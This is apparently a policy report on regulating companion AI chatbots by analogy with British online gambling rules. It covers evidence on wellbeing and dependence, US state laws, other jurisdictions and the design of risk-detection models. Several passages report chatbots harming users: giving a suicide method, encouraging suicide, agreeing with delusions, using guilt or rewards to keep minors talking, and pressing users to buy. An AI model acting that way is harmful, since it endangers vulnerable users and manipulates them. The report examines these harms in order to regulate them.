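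*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Those who kept up heavy use reported slightly lower wellbeing, and spending less time with people face to face accounted for most of the link.

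The link between intensity of use and lower wellbeing through reduced face-to-face time was weak. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less face-to-face time, and each standard deviation of face-to-face time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations.

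Even that may not be an effect of the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues measured face-to-face time only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing and current use. A person whose friends had moved away might see fewer people, and so feel worse and talk to Character.AI more. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

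The premise therefore holds in a modest form. There is good experimental evidence that a warmer chatbot increases attachment, but only weak evidence that long use lowers wellbeing. The evidence for serious harm still consists mostly of individual cases.

### Where the comparison with gambling holds

Online gambling and companion AI are both available at any hour, and both leave a detailed record of what the customer did. Both also reward the user quickly and repeatedly, though a gambler doesn't know when the next win will come. A chatbot, by contrast, guarantees an immediate response, as Vasiliu (2026) points out in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*.

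Heavy use also appears to be concentrated in a minority. Of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. Even in the OpenAI and MIT trial, where everyone had the same minimum usage requirement, most people talked briefly and a few much longer.

The most important difference is that losing money in itself leaves a person worse off. Someone who loses £2,000 a month gambling is poorer by that amount, even if they can afford it. Time spent talking to a companion AI leaves a person worse off only if it takes the place of something better, and for an isolated person it may not.

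A chatbot can also harm a user through what it says, even in a short conversation, whereas the harm from roulette depends on how much the customer stakes and how often.

Finally, a stronger dose usually deepens dependence in gambling and drug use, but Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and that the warmest version put people off. A rule that banned only the most extreme displays of affection might therefore still allow the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

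### Two users with the same four hours a day

Suppose two people each talk to a companion AI for four hours a day, about twice Character.AI's reported average. One is a retired widow whose illness keeps her at home. She talks to it in the afternoons, when she used to watch television, and she still sleeps well and phones her sister as often as before. The other is a 20-year-old student who talks to it from midnight until 4 a.m. He has stopped answering his friends' messages, misses morning classes, and has deleted the app three times and reinstalled it each time.

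A three-hour threshold would flag both people, and a five-hour threshold would flag neither. They differ in what the time has replaced and whether they can stop.

According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), companions can relieve loneliness in isolated people, but heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already have little support. Those who could benefit most may therefore also be most at risk, so isolation alone doesn't show whether a companion will help or harm someone.

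The provider could see only part of the difference between the two users. Its records would show the student's late nights, and he might mention his missed classes in conversation, but it could not see whether the widow still phones her sister. Her situation could also change. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* that vulnerability can emerge through the conversations themselves, so a provider cannot identify every vulnerable person at the start. If the widow began turning her sister away to keep talking to the companion, she might need help even though her hours of use had not changed.

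People can also be harmed while spending much less time with companion AI. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and exclude romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. A single case can't prove that the change helped him. Still, any time limit high enough to allow the widow's use would also have allowed his.

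### When a companion changes or disappears

People who lose an AI companion may grieve for it, whereas a gambler who loses access to a betting site keeps the money they would have staked there. After OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners described feelings close to bereavement, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). Protests led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026).

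Replika users had already been through something similar. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites reports that many were "distraught" when the company scaled back romantic features. The grief can be hard to resolve because, as *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) explains, users may still be able to talk to a companion they feel has died.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for such reactions across the industry. They identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or withdrew a companion. Of these, 19 had enough Reddit discussion to measure changes in the language of posts and comments. The researchers used software to classify the posts and allowed for earlier trends and for changes in unrelated communities.

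When the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, although the uncertainty range for suicidal thoughts included zero. These increases are relative, so if 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before the change, about 22 would have done so afterwards.

Suicidal expression rose more when the company removed something the relationship depended on, such as romantic conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company did not offer practical help, such as a way to save old conversations.

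These results describe communities, so they don't show how many individuals got worse. A controversial change may bring different people to the forum, and software trained on mental health forums could misclassify angry protest as distress. The results are still relevant to the premise that intervening does more good than harm, because providers made 15 of the 30 changes for safety or compliance. One was Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chats. A provider that closes an account to protect someone could cause the kind of distress it hopes to prevent.

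Such distress doesn't prove that the person was addicted. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that the distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, though some cases may also resemble withdrawal from an addictive behaviour.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

The two main psychiatric manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, include gambling disorder but no disorder of chatbot use. Vasiliu distinguishes problematic use, which causes distress or impairs the person's life, from dependence, in which the person feels a need for the chatbot but may not lose control. In addiction, which is more severe, the person loses control, develops tolerance and withdrawal, and continues despite the consequences.

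Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that critics of the idea see too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or impaired functioning.

The comparison is hard to check partly because many questionnaires about technology use borrow their criteria from substance abuse. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites scholars who warn that heavy engagement is not harmful unless it causes distress or impairment. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about questionnaires that combine every answer into one score. Someone who often thinks about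 their AI companion and talks to it to cheer themselves up could score points on such a scale, but people do the same with friends.

Some researchers also treat addiction, dependence and overreliance as the same thing, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of 37 studies of problematic AI use by Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026). Almost all the studies relied on surveys, and more than half were of university students. Vasiliu reports estimates of 17% to 24% for AI dependence among Chinese adolescents and 33% for addictive use among students in Zimbabwe. These figures can't show how many companion users have a problem, because the definitions and questionnaires behind them differ so much.

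Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up gives another reason for doubt. Four weeks after their trial, 62% of respondents in the word-game group were still playing, while only 22% of the Replika group were still chatting. But the researchers had paid these volunteers and assigned them to Replika, and people who seek out a companion may find it harder to give up.

The reply to the critics is that some users do describe losing control. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* draws on discussions in 14 Reddit communities and identifies three patterns, involving role-play, companionship and an endless pursuit of information. Such accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they are evidence that it exists. A person who repeatedly tries and fails to stop needs help even if no diagnostic manual names their condition, and the lack of a name may make that help harder to get. Vasiliu wants clinicians to watch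 for distress, impaired functioning and loss of control, but does not propose a new diagnosis.

Regulators don't have to wait for psychiatrists to settle this. Gambling harm is already broader than gambling disorder, and a duty of care for companion AI could likewise depend on signs of damage or failed attempts to stop. That would also heed Fraser and colleagues' warning against treating users' distress simply as individual illness.

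### Which harms fit the gambling model

Overspending is the companion AI harm that most resembles gambling harm. A provider can see what a user pays for subscriptions and in-app purchases, and a regulator could set thresholds much as it does for gambling deposits. It is unclear how many people this would help. Character.AI's low income per user suggests that most people spend little or nothing, though the average could include a few people who spend far more than they can afford.

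Compulsive use also fits the gambling model fairly well. It develops over weeks, which gives the provider time to notice and respond, and the user may want help. But the provider would need to look for signs beyond hours of use, such as repeated attempts to quit. Gradual withdrawal from other people is harder to handle this way because most of it happens where the provider can't see it.

The gambling model fits poorly when a single reply causes the harm. If a chatbot describes a method of suicide to someone in crisis, the harm may occur in the first conversation, before there is any pattern to detect. A chatbot that encourages suicide is also defective, unlike a slot machine that takes a customer's money as intended, so the provider should fix it for everyone instead of waiting to see which users are at risk. The gambling model becomes useful when warning signs accumulate, as the Raine family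 alleges they did in Adam's messages, and the provider has a chance to act on them.

Reinforced delusions also fit the gambling model poorly, even though they can develop over many conversations. Fraser and colleagues cite reports of manic or psychotic episodes after prolonged chatbot use, and the case of Jaswant Chail, who attempted to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to a Replika-based chatbot. Long hours might be a warning sign, but the danger comes from a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs. It would still agree with them if the user cut back from four hours a day to one. A gambler can see the losses on a bank statement, while someone with a delusion may see nothing wrong and ignore any offer of help. For this harm, testing how the chatbot responds to false beliefs before release would be more useful than counting hours of use.

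## What companion AI laws and proposals already require

Lawmakers have concentrated on what chatbots say to children and to people who are suicidal, the harms that fit the gambling model worst. They have done much less about compulsive use and overspending by adults, where the model fits better.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to help. New York and California now each have a second law, aimed at protecting children.

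### New York and California

New York's first companion AI law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users say and referring those users to a crisis service. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), the provider must also tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

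New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, according to the full text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). A provider that operated without a protocol for 30 days could therefore owe up to $450,000, which would go into a suicide prevention fund. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can also sue under this law, but the text mentions only the attorney general.

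The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) allows anyone injured by a violation to sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The provider must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish its details and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. If a provider skipped 20 of these reminders to a user it knew was 15, and a court counted each one as a violation, the child could claim $20,000, but only after showing that the failures had caused an injury. British gamblers have no comparable right to sue over a breach of the gambling code.

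California's law is broader than New York's partly because its exemptions are narrower. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. To be exempt in California, a bot must be used solely for those purposes.

### When a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts

Referring a user to a hotline may not be enough, because a chatbot could satisfy the requirement in New York or California by repeatedly giving the number to a person who never calls it. Some newer laws require a second step.

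Oregon's governor signed the state legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) on 31 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law requires the provider to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to the 988 crisis line, or to offer a youth helpline if it has identified them as under 25. If the user continues to express such thoughts, the companion must provide "additional intervention", which the provider must determine using clinical best practices and expertise.

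This is the closest American equivalent to the Dutch stepped-care model, but the legislature did not define the intervention. It also assigned the task to the companion, so the law does not clearly require a provider to involve a human. One company might offer to connect the user to a counsellor while another shows a longer message, and both could say that a clinician had approved the plan.

Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* reports. The companion chatbot provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. In the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the second step is also a referral, but to mental health services and in a manner consistent with clinical best practices. The provider must also look for signs of imminent physical violence, which the New York and California laws do not require.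 The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that the act does not define "clinical best practices" or the "evidence-based methods" it requires for detection.

Colorado is trying to define which signs of crisis require escalation. Its governor signed the Chatbot Safety Act on 29 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Tobey and colleagues list Colorado, with Georgia and Oregon, among the states that require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis. In August the attorney general proposed rules to accompany the act, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The draft defines "repeated or severe crisis indicators" as signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk that either recur throughout a user's interactions or indicate heightened risk on a scientifically validated measure.

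The draft gives examples of such measures, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. That question asks how often the person has recently had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Clinicians developed these tools as questions for a person to answer, so a provider would have to ask users the questions or show that software could reach a similar judgement from ordinary conversation.

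The draft also defines a continuous interaction as one that can persist through temporary pauses and across several conversations or chatbot profiles. Without this definition, a provider could restart the three-hour clock whenever a user switched to a different character. The attorney general accepted comments until 26 October 2026, and the draft rules would take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Rules for children

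Oregon and Connecticut come closest to regulating dependence in their rules for children, which apply when a provider knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18. In Oregon, the provider must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from rewarding a child to keep them talking, including on a variable schedule, like a slot machine. It must also try to stop the companion from expressing loneliness or abandonment when the child wants to leave or delete the account.

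The Connecticut General Assembly adopted a similar list and added that providers must have measures to stop the companion from asking a child for a gift or purchase by indicating that their relationship depends on it. Providers must also give children and their parents tools to manage screen time.

Connecticut's enacted rule for children requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent companions from engaging in specified harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe the rule as a foreseeability test, which would forbid offering a companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that it could engage in those interactions. The enacted text has no such test, and FPF doesn't mention foreseeability in its account of the signed law.

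The difference could matter a great deal in court. Under a foreseeability test, a judge would ask what the chatbot might do to a child, whereas the enacted test would have the judge compare the provider's precautions with those of the industry. If most companies did little, a provider could comply by doing little too. British gambling operators can similarly limit their obligations when they decide for themselves what counts as a strong indicator of harm.

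New York's second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), is stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). From 1 January 2027, it bars providers from offering minors twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, claiming a personal relationship with the user, flattery, and unprompted questions about feelings. The chatbot may not use personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

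The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, except tools that can't respond outside a narrow business, research or technical purpose. A provider must also check a user's age by an approved method before offering them the restricted features, so an adult whose age hasn't been checked gets the same version as a child. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and make the provider give up any profits from it.

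Together, the two New York laws could leave a gap in suicide protections for children. The 2025 law defines an AI companion by three traits, all of which must be present. One is asking unprompted emotional questions, which the 2026 law bans for minors. A provider that removed these questions from its children's product could argue that the product was no longer an AI companion under the 2025 law and so did not need a suicide protocol. The 2026 law forbids outputs that promote suicide, but it doesn't require the provider to detect a suicidal child or refer them to anyone.

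California's second law, SB 1119, relies more on testing. In the version CalMatters summarises, from 1 July 2027 a provider must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must also record how it evaluated each harm the law covers and submit to independent audits. Brinsa says California generally requires "reasonable measures", which lets a company cite the process it followed, while New York may hold it responsible for a single bad output.

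The table sets five of these laws beside the steps in the British gambling code.

| Step | British code for online gambling | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | New York, S9051B | Oregon, SB 1546 | Connecticut, Act 26-15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Most online customers | All users of companion chatbots; more for known minors | All users of AI companions | Minors, and users whose age the provider has not checked | All users of AI companions; more for minors | All users of AI companions; more for minors |
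| Monitoring | Seven categories of indicator | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Age only | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm | Risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence |
| Action | Response that fits the risk, up to closing the account | Crisis referral; break reminders for known minors | Crisis referral; regular AI notices | No access to twelve kinds of feature | Crisis referral, then "additional intervention"; break reminders for minors | Crisis referral, then referral to mental health services |
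| Limits on promotion | No marketing or new bonuses after strong indicators of harm | None | None | No emotional appeals to minors | No rewards or guilt messages to keep minors engaged | No requests that minors pay to keep the relationship |
| Evaluation | Effect of each action and of the whole approach | Yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 | None | None | Yearly count of referrals | None |
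| Enforcement | Gambling Commission | Lawsuits by injured users | Attorney general | Attorney general | Lawsuits by injured users | Attorney general |

### Australia, China, the EU and the US Congress

Australia, unlike the American states, has a specialist regulator with standing power over these services, the eSafety Commissioner. The Commissioner approved the Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code, which industry drafted, and enforces it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues consider this arrangement more credible than either the American statutes or self-regulation, but warn that the regulator could grow too close to the companies.

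The code applies to services that can generate or give access to harmful content, whether or not they offer companionship. A provider of generative AI must assess the risk that its system will produce restricted material, such as sexually explicit content or encouragement of self-harm. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether these measures work. If the risk is medium, it can either restrict access by age or reduce the risk of harmful outputs, with regular tests of its safeguards. Platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, must also require their customers to comply and report to the regulator.

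The Australian regulator could therefore act against a provider before anyone was hurt, as a gambling regulator can. But the code regulates content, so it would not stop a companion that never produced anything explicit or violent from encouraging a lonely adult to talk to it all night.

Draft rules on human-like AI, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025, would go further. They would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they find extreme emotion or addiction. The service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user said they intended to kill themselves, staff would have to take over the conversation. Most of these duties would apply to adults too. Any final version may differ, but the draft shows that a government can at least write a duty to check users for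 dependence.

The EU has no statute specifically for companion AI. Fraser and colleagues note that EU law treated companion chatbots as a low-risk use of AI, subject only to basic transparency requirements under Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers must tell people they are dealing with AI, much as in New York. Rules on medical devices, data protection, online platforms and product liability may also apply, depending on the product.

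*It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) stated on 30 November 2026 that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. For now, American users' protection depends on the state they live in.

### What an adult user gets

These laws do little about dependence, as the case of the 20-year-old student who talks to his companion from midnight until 4 a.m. shows. In New York, he would see a notice when he started and again at 3 a.m. that he was not communicating with a human. California and Oregon would require a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the companion for a human. Connecticut has the same condition but would require the provider to keep the notice visible or repeat it every three hours.

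The student almost certainly knows already that he is talking to a machine. Fraser and colleagues think notices saying so are cheap and may help some people, but they point out that users can respond with strong emotion to a chatbot they know isn't human. None of the five American statutes in the table requires the provider to notice the student's late nights or his attempts to quit. All except New York's second law require providers to watch adults for signs of suicide risk, so providers will already be analysing adults' conversations, but they have no duty under these laws to look for anything less acute.

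OpenAI does some of this voluntarily. Fraser and colleagues report that its safety measures respond to signs of psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and they consider this a significant step beyond existing regulation. But nobody outside OpenAI can enforce these measures, and the company publishes little about how they work.

The statutes also require few steps between a routine notice and a crisis referral. Oregon requires additional intervention only when a user continues to express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Gambling operators can step in gradually, from sending a message to setting a limit, but the statutes require nothing equivalent for the student unless he becomes suicidal.

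The five statutes also have no equivalent of Britain's ban on marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm. If an adult user told the companion that he had borrowed money to pay for its premium voice, the provider could still offer him the next upgrade that evening. Connecticut's rule on purchases wouldn't help him because it protects only minors, and it covers only requests that present the purchase as necessary to the relationship. New York can take away a provider's profits only if the provider breaks the rules on features for minors.

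An unusual Connecticut rule protects adult subscribers. Since 1 October 2026, companies must give customers written notice of the key terms before selling them an AI subscription, including whether the company can later limit or remove functions. This could warn people that a companion may change, but it would not stop the change or help anyone distressed by it.

The laws also do little to measure results. California and Oregon require providers to count crisis referrals, but not to find out whether anyone used them. A provider might report 10,000 referrals because many users were in danger, or because its software mistook song lyrics for signs of a crisis. California's law limits the annual report to the listed information, so the state can't use it to ask about outcomes. New York's 2025 law has no reporting requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion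 Laws* notes.

Colorado is the main exception. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act lets the attorney general require any extra metrics needed to judge whether safeguards and response protocols work reliably. The office decided to write rules partly because the act doesn't explain what providers' reports should contain. If the final rules required providers to report what happened after a referral, and not just more counts, Colorado would have something close to the British duty to evaluate.

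### Proposals for a wider duty

Fraser and colleagues sort existing measures into three groups: those that restrict access and content, those that address unhealthy relationships with a chatbot, and those that hold the provider accountable. They find that no regime combines all three well. Australia is strong on content and accountability but should do more about relationships. OpenAI does the most about relationships but is weak on accountability.

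Even the three combined would not satisfy them, so they propose an open-ended duty. Dependence and withdrawal from other people can emerge gradually from private conversations, so they want providers to respond as a user's situation changes. They also want providers to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice, which might reduce the distress that followed some of the abrupt changes to Replika and ChatGPT, though nobody seems to have tested this.

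Wu starts from care ethics, which bases obligations on relationships and need. In the abstract published by Legal Theory Blog, Wu argues that EU law protects individual rights and regulates products, and that neither approach suits companion AI, for three reasons. First, a companion can damage someone's relationships without clearly violating any of their rights. Second, the law tends to treat vulnerability as a fixed characteristic, such as being a child, but a user can become vulnerable through the conversations themselves. Third, the law regulates companion AI as a product, but a companion that supports someone for months needs continuing oversight.

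The gambling model offers a practical answer to the last two problems because operators must monitor every customer from the day the account opens. Wu's own solution is modest, because the relational duty would guide how courts and regulators interpret existing law, including fundamental rights, without a new statute. Wu distinguishes four types of companion AI, only one of which is a medical device, so the strict rules on medical devices would not cover most products.

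Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants Congress to create a duty of care towards minors. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm when they design, develop and run a chatbot. They would also have to test it for risks to children and publish the results. If a child were harmed, the duty would give the family a clearer way to sue.

The group mainly argues that companies can abandon voluntary commitments when these become inconvenient. It says that large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also cites an October 2026 assessment in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group argues that a required risk assessment could probably have caught this problem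 before release.

This kind of testing works better for harms that a single reply can cause than for compulsive use, which may appear only after months. The proposal also does not cover adults such as the student.

### The case for narrower rules

Business groups object most strongly to broad definitions. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's second law would cover homework tools, coding assistants and reading aids that pose none of the risks of companions. Legislators changed the definition, but the final version still covers general assistants. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, told lawmakers much the same and added that the vague wording raises free speech concerns.

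CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that the bill's subjective definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. It wanted the bill to cover children under 13 instead of everyone under 18, and said the bill conflicted with the state's 2025 law. An age limit of 13 would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

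Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum of how a rule could harm a child. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Under New York's limit on memory, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. The Forum also asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or illegal flattery. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot colder to a child who needs reassurance.

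Others object to the cost. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators made it less prescriptive. TechNet, another industry group, was concerned about overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on startups. A small provider could comply with twelve state laws by applying the strictest rule everywhere, but its users in other states would then lose features that their own lawmakers chose to allow.

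The evidence that long use harms adults is weak, which also supports a narrower approach, as does the distress that followed when providers took companions away. A legislator could reasonably require crisis protocols now, since few people object to them, and wait for better trials before regulating attachment between adults and chatbots. Waiting would leave users like the student at risk while trials of heavy use are run, which could take years.

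Many of the objections are to bans on particular outputs. A duty to notice and respond to signs of harm would let a chatbot remember a peanut allergy, and it would rarely affect someone using a coding assistant for work. But it would make the complaint about vagueness harder to answer. Connecticut already uses the phrase "inappropriate emotional dependence" without defining it. Providers there must stop their chatbots from encouraging such dependence in children, whereas a gambling-style duty would require them to recognise it in individual adults.

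## Detecting users at risk

A provider would have to notice dependence in an adult user before it could respond. British gambling operators must similarly detect customers at risk, using at least seven categories of indicator. These categories are a reasonable starting point for companion AI.

### The seven British categories

The Gambling Commission gives examples of each category in its guidance. The table sets some of them beside possible equivalents for companion AI. "Guess" marks signs that seem plausible but that researchers don't appear to have tested for a link to harm.

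| British category | Gambling examples | Possible companion AI equivalent | Evidence for the equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer spend | High deposits compared with other customers | High total spending on subscriptions and in-app purchases | Guess |
| Patterns of spend | Binges; rising deposits; large sums on payday | Many purchases in one night; spending that rises every month | Guess |
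| Time spent | Longer sessions; overnight play | Hours per day; conversations that last through the night | Weak for hours; guess for night use |
| Behaviour | Chasing losses; erratic betting | Using the companion mainly to manage feelings | Moderate |
| Customer-led contact | Anger; talk of the damage gambling is doing | Mentions of missed work, lost sleep or neglected friends | Plausible, because the user reports the harm; little tested |
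| Use of control tools | Repeated time-outs; limits too high to matter | Switching off break reminders; deleting and reinstalling the app | Guess |
| Account signs | Failed deposits; several payment methods | Failed payments; several accounts | Guess |

Spending is an obvious marker of risk in gambling because losing money is part of the harm. *Development of lower-risk guidelines for online sports and race betting in Australia* (Heirene, Chandrakumar and colleagues) used betting records to derive limits, including four deposits a month and 2% of pre-tax household income. People who exceeded more of the limits were generally more likely to report harm. Similar limits for companion AI might catch overspending, but they would miss anyone who uses a free account compulsively.

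Some evidence supports treating time spent using a chatbot as a marker of risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, both in the OpenAI and MIT trial and outside it. Time spent could therefore help identify users at risk even if it does not cause the dependence.

Choosing a number of hours is harder. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) reports that Dutch gambling operators must look out for customers who play for more than six hours in 24. This threshold would miss the student, who uses his companion for four hours a night. Night use would distinguish him from the housebound widow, and the Commission cites research in which the highest-risk gamblers were much more likely to play overnight. But someone using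 a companion at 3 a.m. may work night shifts or be recently bereaved.

The best evidence concerns why people use AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 American adults a year after an experiment on social and emotional AI use. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's motives a year earlier also predicted problematic use, with a correlation of 0.51 for social motives such as relieving loneliness.

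Part of the 0.69 probably comes from how the study measured emotional and problematic use. Suh and colleagues measured both in the same survey, and the questionnaire they adapted to measure problems itself covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety. The highest frequency option was "multiple times per day", so the survey couldn't distinguish 20 minutes of daily use from six hours. Few participants had serious problems, and only seven scored above the midpoint of the scale. Still, the result suggests that a provider tracking only time spent would miss an important sign of risk.

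Repeated attempts to stop could also be a sign of risk. *Frictionless Love* (2026) lists relapse among six signs of behavioural addiction to an AI companion, along with withdrawal symptoms and damage to relationships or work. A provider could see that a user keeps reinstalling its app if they return to the same account each time. The provider could also learn from how people use time limits and break reminders, but only if it offered them.

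Of the indicators used to detect gamblers at risk, customer-led contact changes most when applied to companion AI. Gamblers write to customer support occasionally, but conversation is the service a companion AI provides, so this category could cover everything a user types.

### How a risk model is built

No single marker is reliable enough, so operators combine several into a risk score. Many use machine learning to identify, from past cases, which patterns tend to accompany harm.

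The developer first has to choose an outcome for the model to predict. Of the 31 academic studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed, 12 used answers to a survey such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Some of the others used self-exclusion, a customer's own request to be barred. Self-exclusion is a poor proxy for gambling problems, because few people with gambling problems exclude themselves and some people exclude themselves for other reasons.

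In *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling Account-Based Tracking*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) looked for the nine diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder in customers' records. They used the first three months of data on 982 gamblers, including deposits, hours and contacts with customer service. Catania worked for the gambling operator Kindred. Companion AI providers have no equivalent official diagnosis to work from, but they could train a model to predict questionnaire results, clinical interview findings or requests for help. Cancelled subscriptions would be a bad outcome to predict, because the model would learn to identify bored users instead of users at risk.

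To train a model, the developer then needs records of people whose outcomes are known. *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and matched their scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index to their account records. Its models learned to distinguish people who scored 8 or more from those who scored 1 to 7. The most useful predictors were age, deposits per active day, average stake and the number of days since the last bet. Thirty days of records worked about as well as six months, so an operator could assess new customers fairly soon after they join.

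A companion AI provider could do the same by inviting a random sample of users to complete a questionnaire and matching the answers to their logs. It would have to account for who declined, because if people in the worst state ignored the invitation, the model's training data would consist mostly of milder cases.

The model gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the operator acts. A low threshold catches more people who are being harmed but also more who are fine. Operators can be penalised for missing people. In March 2025 the Gambling Commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly because the company had failed to recognise that a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days was at risk. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) describes the case.

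Finally, the developer must validate the model on people whose data was not used to train it, because the model may rely on patterns peculiar to the original group. Ghaharian and colleagues report that gambling models transfer poorly between brands and over time, so a model that works for one companion app may fail on another, or on the same app after an update changes how people use it.

They also warn that a model may only learn to tell regular gamblers from occasional ones. A companion AI model with this fault would flag the widow because she talks to it every day. To test for this fault, a developer could compare harmed and unharmed people who use the service for the same number of hours.

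### How accurate the gambling models are

Heirene and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75 for models that used only account data. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a randomly chosen lower-risk one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1, so these models were useful but made many mistakes.

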